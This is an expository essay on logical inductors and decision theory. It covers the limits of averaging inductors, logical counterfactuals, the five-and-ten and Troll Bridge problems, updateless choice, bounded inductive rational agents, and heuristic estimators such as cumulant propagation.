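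For this pair of inductors, any fixed average that gives both some weight, equal or not, can be exploited. If B gets 90 percent of the weight, the average is about 95 cents for true sentences and 5 cents for false ones, and the trader still makes 5 cents a round.

The average of two good reasoners' beliefs can be easy to exploit, even though splitting the difference looks reasonable. In a place where it rains half the time, one weather forecaster might say "50 percent" every day while another always knows whether it will rain. Their average is 75 percent before every wet day and 25 percent before every dry one. Anyone who kept records would notice that it always rains after a forecast of 75 percent, and would stop treating that forecast as a 75 percent chance.

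In this case, we should give up the intuition that the beliefs are reasonable. The averaged market is poorly calibrated, because nearly all the sentences it prices near 75 cents turn out to be true. Calibration is one of the reasons people came to admire logical inductors. The trader that exploits the market also collects real money, since the deductive process settles every φₙ, so a rule that counted only money made would also exclude this market.

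The result shows that two reasoners shouldn't pool their opinions by a fixed average when one of them can answer questions that the other can't. They could still pool them by giving more weight to whoever has done better on similar questions, or by running a third inductor whose traders can see both sets of prices. Such a trader would soon learn to follow B's prices for the φₙ.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post notes that A and B have very different strengths, and asks whether averaging would work if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices. The commenters didn't settle this. In the proof, B can predict A but A learns nothing from B, so the example doesn't cover two reasoners that communicate with each other.

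The proof also leaves open what happens to limit beliefs. Since the deductive process eventually settles each φₙ, A and B end up agreeing about all of them and disagree only about what to believe in the meantime. In *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Eisenstat asked whether the average of two inductors' limit beliefs is always the limit of some inductor. A reply gave a partial answer from a conversation with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis. If every possible weighting is allowed, some mixtures can't be limits, because there are uncountably many weightings but only countably many programs, and so only countably many logical inductors. This follows from counting alone, so it is no criticism of the mixtures. The reply described rational or computable weights, such as an equal split, as the interesting case and left it open.

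## Why can a logical inductor not say what would follow from another choice?

A program that compares two options has to evaluate what would happen if it produced an output that it will not in fact produce. Suppose a program will output 10 on some input. The claim that it outputs 5 on that input is then mathematically false, like a wrong claim about a digit of pi. The program must work out what would follow from this false claim before it has determined which of the two outputs it will produce.

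A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. Mathematicians often make such claims. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone asks a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and she answers that there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. Once the theorem is proved a year later, "1 would equal 2" becomes an equally valid but much worse answer, because standard logic lets one derive anything from a falsehood.

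*Logical Induction* (2016) lists sensible answers to questions about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true as its sixteenth desideratum, and calls it "unclear" whether logical inductors give them. Until the deductive process rules out the worlds where Fermat's last theorem fails, a logical inductor has to allow for them in its prices. If the proof takes a long time to find, those prices are probably sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee of this. In the limit, the theorem's negation has probability zero, so computing a probability conditional on it would require dividing by zero.

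The gap matters most for agents that make decisions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named logical counterfactuals as one of two promising routes to a theory of ideal choice. An agent usually compares the expected payoffs conditional on each action. But a perfect Bayesian who knows her own program also knows what it will output, so she gives every other action probability zero. Her expected payoff for those actions is then zero divided by zero (Demski and Garrabrant 2019, *Embedded Agency*).

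A logical inductor can be unsure what a program will output until someone has run it, so it can give each action some positive probability. The expectations conditional on each action are then defined, but they can be badly wrong even when the choice is trivial.

### Five dollars forever

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Garrabrant formalized the problem for logical inductors in a 2017 post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. On day n the agent looks up the inductor's expected payoff given that it takes 5 and given that it takes 10. It takes 5 if the first is higher, and otherwise it takes 10. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors the agent settles on 5 and never learns to take 10.

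His construction gives one trader most of the money in the market, which is possible because starting wealth can be chosen freely. This trader bets that taking 5 will pay five dollars and that taking 10 will pay nothing. No other trader is rich enough to move the prices much, so the agent expects about five dollars from taking 5 and about zero from taking 10. It takes the 5. The trader's bets about taking 5 were accurate, and its bets about taking 10 are cancelled because the agent didn't take 10. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same the next day.

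Traders can make such conditional bets with ordinary shares. To bet on φ given ψ at 30 cents, a trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.3 shares of ψ. If "φ and ψ" costs 30% as much as ψ, the sale covers the purchase. If ψ turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the trader gains and loses nothing. If ψ is true, the trader gains 70 cents when φ is true and loses 30 cents when φ is false.

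Every individual price in this market can be nearly right. Suppose "the agent takes 10" costs 0.1 cents and "the agent takes 10 and gets nothing" costs 0.0999 cents. Both sentences are false, and both prices are within a tenth of a cent of the correct value, zero. But the second price divided by the first gives the inductor's probability that the agent would get nothing if it took the 10, which is 99.9%. As the days pass, the criterion forces both prices toward zero, but it doesn't control their ratio.

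A logical inductor recovers from a day of bad beliefs, but here the bad belief lasts forever because it stops the agent from taking the one action that would correct it.

Sam Eisenstat replied that this particular example is solved if the inductor's prices are always propositionally consistent and it prices every proved sentence at exactly a dollar, as a restricted version of LIA does. Once the deductive process has published "if the agent takes 10, it gets ten dollars", the price of "the agent takes 10 and gets nothing" is exactly zero. The conditional expectation is then correct as long as "the agent takes 10" has a price above zero, however rich the hostile trader is.

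The fix works only if the agent has the proof in time. Eisenstat noted that the research was aimed at decisions where an agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action leads to and must generalize from experience instead. The five-and-ten problem only illustrates that harder case.

Another commenter asked whether the difficulty was a single very rich trader. If so, one might give money to traders who bet that each action has at least a small chance, and let the rich trader lose to them. Eisenstat answered that this wouldn't work, because the rich trader's conditional bets lose money only if the agent takes the other action. He agreed that the example is a worst case. Researchers often use such cases because it is hard to work out in detail how a market of traders will behave.

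### The same mistake without a market

Garrabrant thought both obstacles in his post could also arise outside logical induction. He had good evidence for this in the case of the five-and-ten problem, because agents that use proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time searching for proofs about what each action would pay. It takes 5 if it finds a proof that taking 5 pays more than taking 10, and otherwise it takes 10. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets five dollars, and if the agent takes 10 it gets nothing". Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. It then takes 5 and gets five dollars, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because "the agent takes 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.

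So if S is provable, then S is true, and the agent's axioms can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove S itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of S and takes the five dollars. More thinking doesn't help, since every step is valid.

One patch is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent takes any action that it can prove it won't take. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it can never prove that it won't take a given action, so it can't reject an action by this kind of argument.

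An agent can be slightly unsure of what it will do and still judge its other options badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a robot that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The robot can work out a probability for what happens if it goes right, but it expects that its circuits would then be broken and that it would probably fare badly. If that expectation is its only reason for going left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

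In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried giving each trader a possible action as input and having it trade as if the agent were going to take that action. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The market produces a separate set of prices for each action, and the agent picks the action with the best expected outcome according to its prices. The scheme then scores the traders on the trades they made when given the action the agent took.

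This avoids dividing by the probability of an action. But a rich trader could still trade accurately when told "5" and absurdly when told "10", and as long as the agent takes 5, the trader's score won't suffer. Benson-Tilsen offered the scheme as a natural baseline and conceded that it probably has this problem.

### Trying everything now and then

If the problem is that the agent never takes the ten, the obvious remedy is to make it take the ten occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small threshold ε, such as 1%, and otherwise decides as before.

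If the agent would always take 5 without this rule, then with the rule it takes 10 exactly when the price of "the agent takes 10" is below one cent. This is another sentence that is true only when its own price is low enough, so its price settles near one cent. The sentence is then true on about one day in a hundred, with no pattern that an efficient trader can detect. On those days the agent gets ten dollars, and the rich trader loses its bets that taking 10 would pay nothing. The trader eventually runs out of money, and the agent comes to take 10 on about 99% of days.

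Exploring also makes the agent keep trying the worse option, and some options are much worse than taking a five-dollar bill. An agent that explores forever will eventually try every action available to it, including any that would destroy the world.

Garrabrant thought there was a deeper problem. An agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule forced it to, and the consequences may differ. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. If her program steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not reject her over a single one. So whenever she explores by stealing, it seems to turn out well. If she concluded from this that she should adopt a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that in her code and reject her.

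Exploration leads to the same kind of wrong lesson in *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor rewards people for what it expects them to do. In one version, you may take a big box or both the big box and a small one. The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both gets you an extra dollar whatever is in the big box, but the big box is empty if the predictor expected you to take both.

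Garrabrant's version keeps the five and the ten but adds a reward for being an agent that the inductor expects to take the five. If q is the inductor's probability that the agent will take 5, the agent's payoff is

(amount taken + 100 · q) / 1,000.

On any given day, q is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the agent can look it up, so taking 10 always pays 0.005 more than taking 5. The inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so exploring also shows that 10 pays more. The agent therefore settles on taking 10 almost every day, q stays close to zero, and the agent earns about 0.010 a day. If it settled on 5, q would be close to 1 and it would earn about 0.105 a day.

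A stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. If q came from a predictor that could foresee even the agent's exploration, exploring into 5 would earn 0.105 and exploring into 10 would earn 0.010, and the agent would learn to take 5. In Garrabrant's example, though, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so the agent learns nothing new about the prediction from its own action.

Garrabrant also applied this to the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other (defecting), but both do better if neither does. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of about equal power that tries to copy it, and that both start out cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't predict it and still cooperates, so the agent gains. The agent therefore learns to defect. Once the opponent learns to expect this, it defects too, and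 both end up worse off.

### A secret worth keeping

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even when the predictor is powerful. In this problem the agent learns a random bit b, either 0 or 1, before it chooses. The predictor doesn't know the bit, but it can work out perfectly what the agent would do in either case. The payoff is

(amount taken + b · 100 · r) / 1,000,

where r is the predictor's probability that the agent takes 5 if the bit is 0. So the agent can earn a large bonus when the bit is 1, but the size of the bonus depends on what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

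| What the agent does | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always takes 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Takes 5 if b = 0 and 10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

An agent that uses a logical inductor ends up almost always taking 10. When it sees a 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so 10 is worth more. When it sees a 1, its choice cannot change what it would have done after a 0. Each choice is right when considered alone, but together they earn an average of 0.010 when 0.0575 was available.

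Garrabrant argued that the problem, though it looks contrived, comes up whenever someone has a secret to keep and is central to poker. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then announces his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card saves her money, since Bob will say zero. But if she always shows her low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she loses only 25 cents.

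Before the cards are dealt, Alice would like to commit to keeping them hidden. Garrabrant's agent would also like to bind itself before it learns the bit. Garrabrant took this as a bad sign for any theory of choice, because an agent that would prefer to replace its way of deciding may well do so, and it is then hard to say what the theory predicts.

A Bayesian can avoid this problem with *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. She uses her prior, the probabilities she had before she learned anything, to pick the best complete policy, which says what to do in each case. She follows that policy instead of updating on the bit and then choosing. In the hidden-bit problem, this gives the third row of the table.

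A logical inductor has no prior to go back to. A Bayesian's current beliefs are her prior plus her evidence, so she can remove the evidence and recover sensible opinions about everything that might happen. An inductor's current prices come from a long contest among traders, and updating its first prices on later proofs by Bayes' theorem wouldn't reproduce what the inductor has learned from that contest. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant argue that going back to earlier beliefs works only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Any reasoner of realistic size will think of new possibilities as it goes along.

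An agent could compromise by choosing its policy for day n with the prices from some earlier day f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, for instance, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,000,000 with the prices from about day 20. In a 2019 discussion, Demski explained that the more slowly f grows, the less the policy depends on things the agent would have been better off not knowing, but the longer the policy takes to become any good. The criterion doesn't specify the right f, and the prices on day 20 may still be nonsense.

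### Should "if I did" mean the same as "given that I do"?

In these examples the agent treats its action as evidence about the outcome. To estimate what taking the ten would lead to, it asks what it would expect if it learned that it had taken the ten. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*. Its main rival, *causal decision theory*, relies on a separate judgment about what the action would cause. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential theorist facing a very good predictor takes only the big box, because people who do so usually find it full. A causal theorist usually takes both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

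Demski has argued that an agent's counterfactual beliefs should agree with its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can take the agent's money. This is a reason to doubt that a logical inductor needs a separate set of counterfactual beliefs.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor thinks it is 50% likely to take both boxes. Conditional on taking both, it expects to get $1. But by its counterfactual judgment, taking both would bring $6, which is the certain dollar plus a 50% chance of $10. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a bet for $1 that pays $6 minus whatever the boxes contain if the agent takes both. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being paid $5, so it buys the bet. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 50 cents. If the agent considers taking only the big box, the bet is worth nothing because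 it pays only if the agent takes both. If the agent considers taking both, it now values the bet by its counterfactual judgment, at $6 minus $6, which is also nothing. So it sells the bet whichever choice it makes, and loses 50 cents overall.

The argument has been discussed online, and a philosophy journal has published a related one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two scenarios in which causal decision theory leads an agent to lose money voluntarily.

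The main limitation is that the action must have a positive probability. If the agent is certain it won't take both boxes, it won't pay anything for a bet that depends on its doing so. Demski acknowledged this, and also noted in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that the possible loss is proportional to the probability of the action. Logical induction allows limited losses, so an agent could satisfy it and still keep some strange counterfactual beliefs about things it hardly ever does, which are the beliefs that caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

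### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes an example that poses a problem for his own view, and he credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

In the probabilistic version, the agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable. Under its form of the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it compares the expected payoffs given each action, and stays put if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent's logic is consistent, it never crosses for that reason, so it could cross safely.

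But the agent can prove that crossing would be a disaster. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Now reason as the agent would:

1. Suppose that D is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. Since D is provable, the agent's expected payoff given that it crosses is −10. That is less than 0, so the agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and so the troll blows up the bridge.
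4. Therefore, if D is provable, D is true.

By Löb's theorem, D is provable. The agent is then certain that the bridge would blow up under it, and it never crosses.

The argument works just as well if the explosion loses the agent only a millionth of a unit, and however confident the agent was that its logic is sound. A careful agent would weigh the risk, so the agent isn't just being careful because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

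Some readers of the post argued that the agent may be right to infer that its logic is broken if it steps onto the bridge, since anyone who knew its program and saw it do so could correctly infer the same. Demski conceded that this reasoning could be sane for an agent that acts only on proofs, but not for one that can take a calculated risk. He compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate in four moves. She decides against it because she reasons that only bad players give up their queens, and a bad player would bungle the next four moves. She should judge the move by its results on the board before she considers what it implies about her skill.

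Demski reported that logical inductors have the same problem, though he left out the proof. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent is exploring. An agent that uses a logical inductor and explores occasionally might cross safely for a long time, collecting its 10 each day, then find the argument above and stop crossing. One commenter doubted that the argument carries over to an agent that has looked at only finitely many proofs, since Löb's theorem is about provability with no limit on proof length. Versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length exist, but without a written proof, the claim about inductors is less secure than the one about ideal Bayesians.

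*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* first presented the example, without a troll, as an objection to the idea that the real consequences of an action are the ones with short proofs. Together with the five-and-ten problem, the example creates a dilemma for the designer of an agent. An agent without the chicken rule or something like it may reject a good action because it knows it won't take that action, but an agent with the rule may reject a good action because it thinks only a broken agent would take it.

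Demski proposed a way out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). An agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but the agent shouldn't compute them from the conditional ones. Suppose the agent has the counterfactual belief that crossing would pay 10. Then the second step of the argument fails. Even if D were provable, the agent might still cross because it thought crossing was a good idea, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Without that step there is no proof of D, so the agent's conditional expectation for crossing can also be 10. The two expectations then agree, and would differ only in a situation that never arises.

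It is unclear how an agent could learn beliefs like that. One could add sentences of the form "if I took both boxes, I would get $1" to the inductor's language and let traders bet on them. But in Newcomb's problem this seems to reward the wrong traders. Suppose the agent takes only the big box and finds $10. Some traders bet that it would have found $11 by taking both boxes, on the assumption that its choice has no effect on the contents. Others bet that it would have found $1, on the assumption that the predictor would have foreseen the choice. Nothing settles these bets, so if the first group dominates the market, the price can stay at $11 forever and the second group never gets its money back.

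With ordinary conditional bets, the second group would get a refund whenever the agent took only the big box, and would win when it took both. But the prices of those bets respond to proofs about what an action leads to, which is how the trouble at the bridge began. Demski wanted refundable bets whose prices don't respond to such proofs, but as of 2021 he had not managed to construct them. He also acknowledged that none of this would help with the hidden bit.

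### Is the criterion to blame?

One possible defense is that the criterion is a theory of belief, and choosing well is a separate problem. Ordinary probability theory can be defended the same way. Causal and evidential decision theorists accept the same laws of probability but disagree about how to use them to make choices, and hardly anyone thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the laws are wrong. Demski has said that logical induction greatly improved his understanding of how mathematicians form conjectures. This understanding is worth having whether or not it helps an agent earn more.

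This defense works well for the Newcomb-like problem and the hidden bit, because the agent's beliefs are accurate in both cases. The prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes that day, and a bit that has come up 1 can't be affected by what the agent would have done with a 0. If there is a mistake, it is in the rule that turns those beliefs into an action.

It works less well for the five-and-ten problem, where the agent goes wrong because it is sure that taking the ten-dollar bill would get it nothing. That is a belief about what follows from a program's output, and a theory of logical uncertainty is supposed to handle such beliefs.

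Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the field, thinks this division of labor is a mistake. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she objected to theories that take a model of the world as given and ask only how to choose with it. Agents have to learn their models, and in her view a type of model is meaningless without an account of how an agent could learn it. For example, any standard trial-and-error learner that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to take only the big box, because that gets it the money. It learns to treat its choice as the cause of the money being there, whatever the physical cause, and doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals to do so.

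Kosoy's approach also gives a reason to reject some of the test cases. In a problem like the hidden bit, the reward depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur, and she doubted that any agent could learn such a rule from experience. The difficulty goes away if the agent can announce commitments in advance, because it can then test how the predictor responds to them. She was also unconvinced by problems with very weak predictors, and once joked about a one-line "predictor" that always defects, with a code comment claiming it does so only because it knows you will.

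Demski agreed that learning and choosing belong together, but he didn't think that repetition solves every case. An agent may face its last Newcomb problem, or care so little about the future that an extra dollar now outweighs later gains. It will then take both boxes, and a predictor that has reasoned about similar agents will have left the big box empty, even if it has never encountered this one. Kosoy answered that an agent with such preferences should take both. Demski replied that the agent would have done better if it were the kind that takes only the big box.

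This disagreement is partly about what the agent is trying to maximize. Garrabrant's agent compares payoffs for a single day, and on any single day taking 10 is better. If it cared about later days, it could try taking 5 for a long stretch and see the inductor's predictions adjust. So his Newcomb-like example doesn't refute Kosoy's claim about patient learners.

Her objection is strongest in the five-and-ten problem, where the inductor's beliefs determine what the agent does, and the agent's actions determine which bets ever pay out. AIXI had the same problem with its lazy policy. The criterion penalizes only mistakes that some trader can profit from, so it can't be the whole standard for a reasoner that controls which of its mistakes come to light. Separating belief from choice is reasonable for a mathematician who only wants to know how far to trust a conjecture, because she doesn't have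 that control. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which Demski co-wrote, drops the separation for agents that act.

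## Have other definitions supplied what is missing?

None of the main alternatives to logical induction fills its gaps while keeping all its successes. Some fill a gap but have drawbacks, which matter because a gap counts more heavily against a definition if a rival has filled it without drawbacks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory of logical inductors gives no usable estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, a gap that a rival could fill.

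### Testing promises instead of pricing sentences

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, judges an agent by its choices. In each round the agent chooses from a finite set of options and estimates the reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option each round and promises a reward for taking it.

The definition has two conditions. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent needs a reason to ignore it. To get one, the agent tests the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends, and keeps a record:

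record = the sum, over all tests so far, of (reward − promise).

The agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit. An agent that meets both conditions for every efficiently computable hypothesis is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*.

Such an agent solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the five-dollar bill gives a reward of 0.5 and the ten gives 1, and one hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. That hypothesis's record stays at zero however often the agent tests it, so the agent's estimate can be below 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must take the ten in nearly every round.

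The definition assigns no reward to an option that the agent didn't take, so it has no counterpart to the rich trader's cancelled bets. The general theorem covers any option that guarantees some payoff whenever the agent takes it. If an efficient program can identify the option and compute the guarantee, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent therefore learns to take only the big box.

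Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately left out the rewards of untaken options. In the usual theory of trial-and-error learning, which includes them, an agent should keep its *regret* small. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what the best option would have earned. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which keeping regret small means earning less. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes B has zero regret but earns only 0.25.

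### What the agent still lacks

The guarantees of this theory are asymptotic too. If we change an agent's choices and estimates in a million rounds, without affecting later rewards, the averages and records change by a finite amount and the agent still meets both conditions. So the definition doesn't constrain any single round. According to Oesterheld and colleagues in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, a theory that gives the right odds, in practice, for a bet on something like Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist." Their agent has to learn to bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, but it may start out betting at any odds.

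As with LIA, one can say more about the particular algorithm that meets the definition, which holds an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, such as 1/(n · i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent eventually gives every hypothesis another chance.

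The proof shows that the agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance it has received. With the allowance above, that is at most about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round. This bound holds at finite times, but it limits only overestimation, and an agent can make accurate estimates and still choose poorly.

Suppose that the first hypothesis on the list recommends the five-dollar bill and promises 0.5, that the twentieth recommends the ten and promises 1, and that no other hypothesis gets in the way. The twentieth can't outbid the first until its wealth passes 0.5. Its allowances add up to

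(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / 400,

which doesn't reach 0.5 until after round 10⁸⁶. Until then the agent takes the five every time.

With a larger allowance of 1/(√n · i²), which also meets the requirements of the proof, the twentieth hypothesis gets its chance much sooner, after about 10,000 rounds. But the limit on average overestimation at that point rises from 0.0016 to about 0.03. The designer of the auction can thus give up some accuracy for faster learning, and can calculate the tradeoff in a simple case like this one. Nobody has worked out a comparable tradeoff for logical inductors.

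The agent also has to keep testing hypotheses that promise too much. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends a terrible option, promises a reward of 1 for it, and must bid at least 0.5 to win. It pays at least 0.5 for each win and gets nothing back. With the smaller allowance, it can win at most 28 times in the first million rounds. Those wins do little harm if the option merely wastes a turn, but if the option is fatal, the agent doesn't survive the first test. The theory therefore still has the main drawback of exploration, although it doesn't require the agent to explore at random.

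The theory is also unlikely to help with the hidden bit, because it requires only the best reward in the current round. When two of these agents play each other, their play can settle close to any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes mutual cooperation, which Garrabrant's agent unlearned, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate.

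The main thing the theory gives up is beliefs. A logical inductor prices every sentence, and its prices come to fit the logical relations among the sentences. The new agent gives only one estimate per round, for the option it takes. Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether some change to the definition would also make the agent's estimates coherent. Their theory is therefore a less complete replacement for logical induction for a mathematician who wants to know how far to trust a conjecture than for an agent choosing between bills.

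### An estimate from the arguments in hand

A mathematician with a good argument for a conjecture but no proof wants to know what to believe today. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed a kind of program for this, called a *heuristic estimator*. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It has to weigh the arguments but doesn't have to find them, just as a proof checker doesn't have to find proofs.

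*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, the expected value of each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. Once all 20 digits have been proved, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

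Unlike the logical induction criterion, the formal requirements on an estimator apply to every set of arguments, however small. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given the arguments Π. One requirement is *linearity*:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π).

Another requirement is *respect for proofs*. Anyone with a proof that Y is at least zero must be able to turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.

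These requirements supply much of what the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee on any single day. Let X be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then "not φ" corresponds to 1 − X, and linearity makes the two probabilities add up to 1 immediately. An estimator that has received a refutation of "0 = 1" can't keep giving it a probability of 1, as a logical inductor can for 10¹⁰⁰ days. The estimator has to respect only the proofs it has received, so it doesn't have to know every theorem. It must estimate the constant 4 as 4, but it doesn't have to estimate 2 · 2 as 4 until it receives the calculation.

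Linearity and respect for proofs would still let an estimator be 99% sure of a false claim that nobody has refuted. To rule out such guesses, Christiano and colleagues want a principle they call the *presumption of independence*, which treats two things as unrelated until an argument shows a connection. For example, about one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about N/(ln N)² of the numbers up to N would start a pair of primes two apart. This grows without limit, so one should expect infinitely many such pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture. One can then argue that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

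### The objection to logical induction

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues objected that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically recognize such an argument. Someone could show it the reasoning about twin primes, and the criterion wouldn't require it to change its price for the conjecture. They accepted that an inductor would eventually learn to trust these arguments, once they had led to good predictions. But that doesn't explain what makes the arguments good, which is what they wanted to know.

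The 2024 paper describes the difference as one between inductive and deductive reasoning. Suppose someone wants to estimate a sum of 2²⁵⁶ numbers. She computes 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and every one is 7. If she reasons inductively, she concludes that the rest are probably about 7 too, and multiplies to estimate the sum. If she reasons deductively, she replaces only her guesses for those 1,000 numbers with the true values, because she hasn't found any reason why the others should be 7. A logical inductor reasons inductively, because it gives more weight to whichever methods have predicted well. Christiano and colleagues want to isolate deductive reasoning, partly because they hope it will show *why* a claim is true.

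This is a fair objection to logical induction as a complete account of mathematical reasoning, but the two approaches can work together. If somebody found a good estimator that ran quickly, a trader could use it to bet, and a logical inductor would come to reflect its estimates wherever betting on them made money.

### What has and hasn't worked

In 2022, no known estimator met all the requirements. The best candidate, *cumulant propagation*, keeps track of selected correlations and treats all the others as zero. It obeys linearity but doesn't respect proofs. For example, suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and that Y and Z do too. If the program isn't tracking the covariance of X and Z, it assumes that this is zero, and its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

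6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

But a square can't be negative. A sensible repair in this case is to guess 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which makes the estimate 0.42. For more complicated correlations, the authors knew of no repair that a program could carry out in a reasonable time.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an algorithm for the simpler problem of estimating how often a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 when its inputs are random. The algorithm satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs, so the two requirements are compatible at least for circuits. A full solution would also have to capture the presumption of independence.

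Christiano and colleagues added a further requirement in 2024, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The estimator's current estimate should equal the estimate it expects to have after seeing more arguments. In the example of the square roots, an estimator that has seen only the first digit should expect its estimate after the second to be 90.5, its current value. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in a similar way, but only asymptotically.

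An estimator could cheat by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and answering them with its current ones, without having improved in any other way. The 2024 paper therefore tried a more objective test, in which the errors must average out over a known range of problems and must not be correlated with the estimates that went into the answer. The natural way to combine two estimates in a weighted sum that passes this test requires the correlation between them. The paper proved that computing this correlation can be as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula, which nobody expects to do efficiently. It conjectured that no efficient method of combining the estimates, weighted sum or not, would pass, and concluded that this route was unlikely to succeed.

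The clearest practical success, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), is limited to simple neural networks whose weights are still random. The usual way to estimate such a network's average error is to run it on many random inputs. The 2026 method estimates it from the network's structure, without any samples, and the paper shows by proof and experiment that this is much more efficient for wide networks. Such methods could be especially useful for rare events, since telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A broader conjecture from 2025 is that some method of this kind can match any estimation procedure. The 2026 result supports it for one kind of network but doesn't supply a general estimator.

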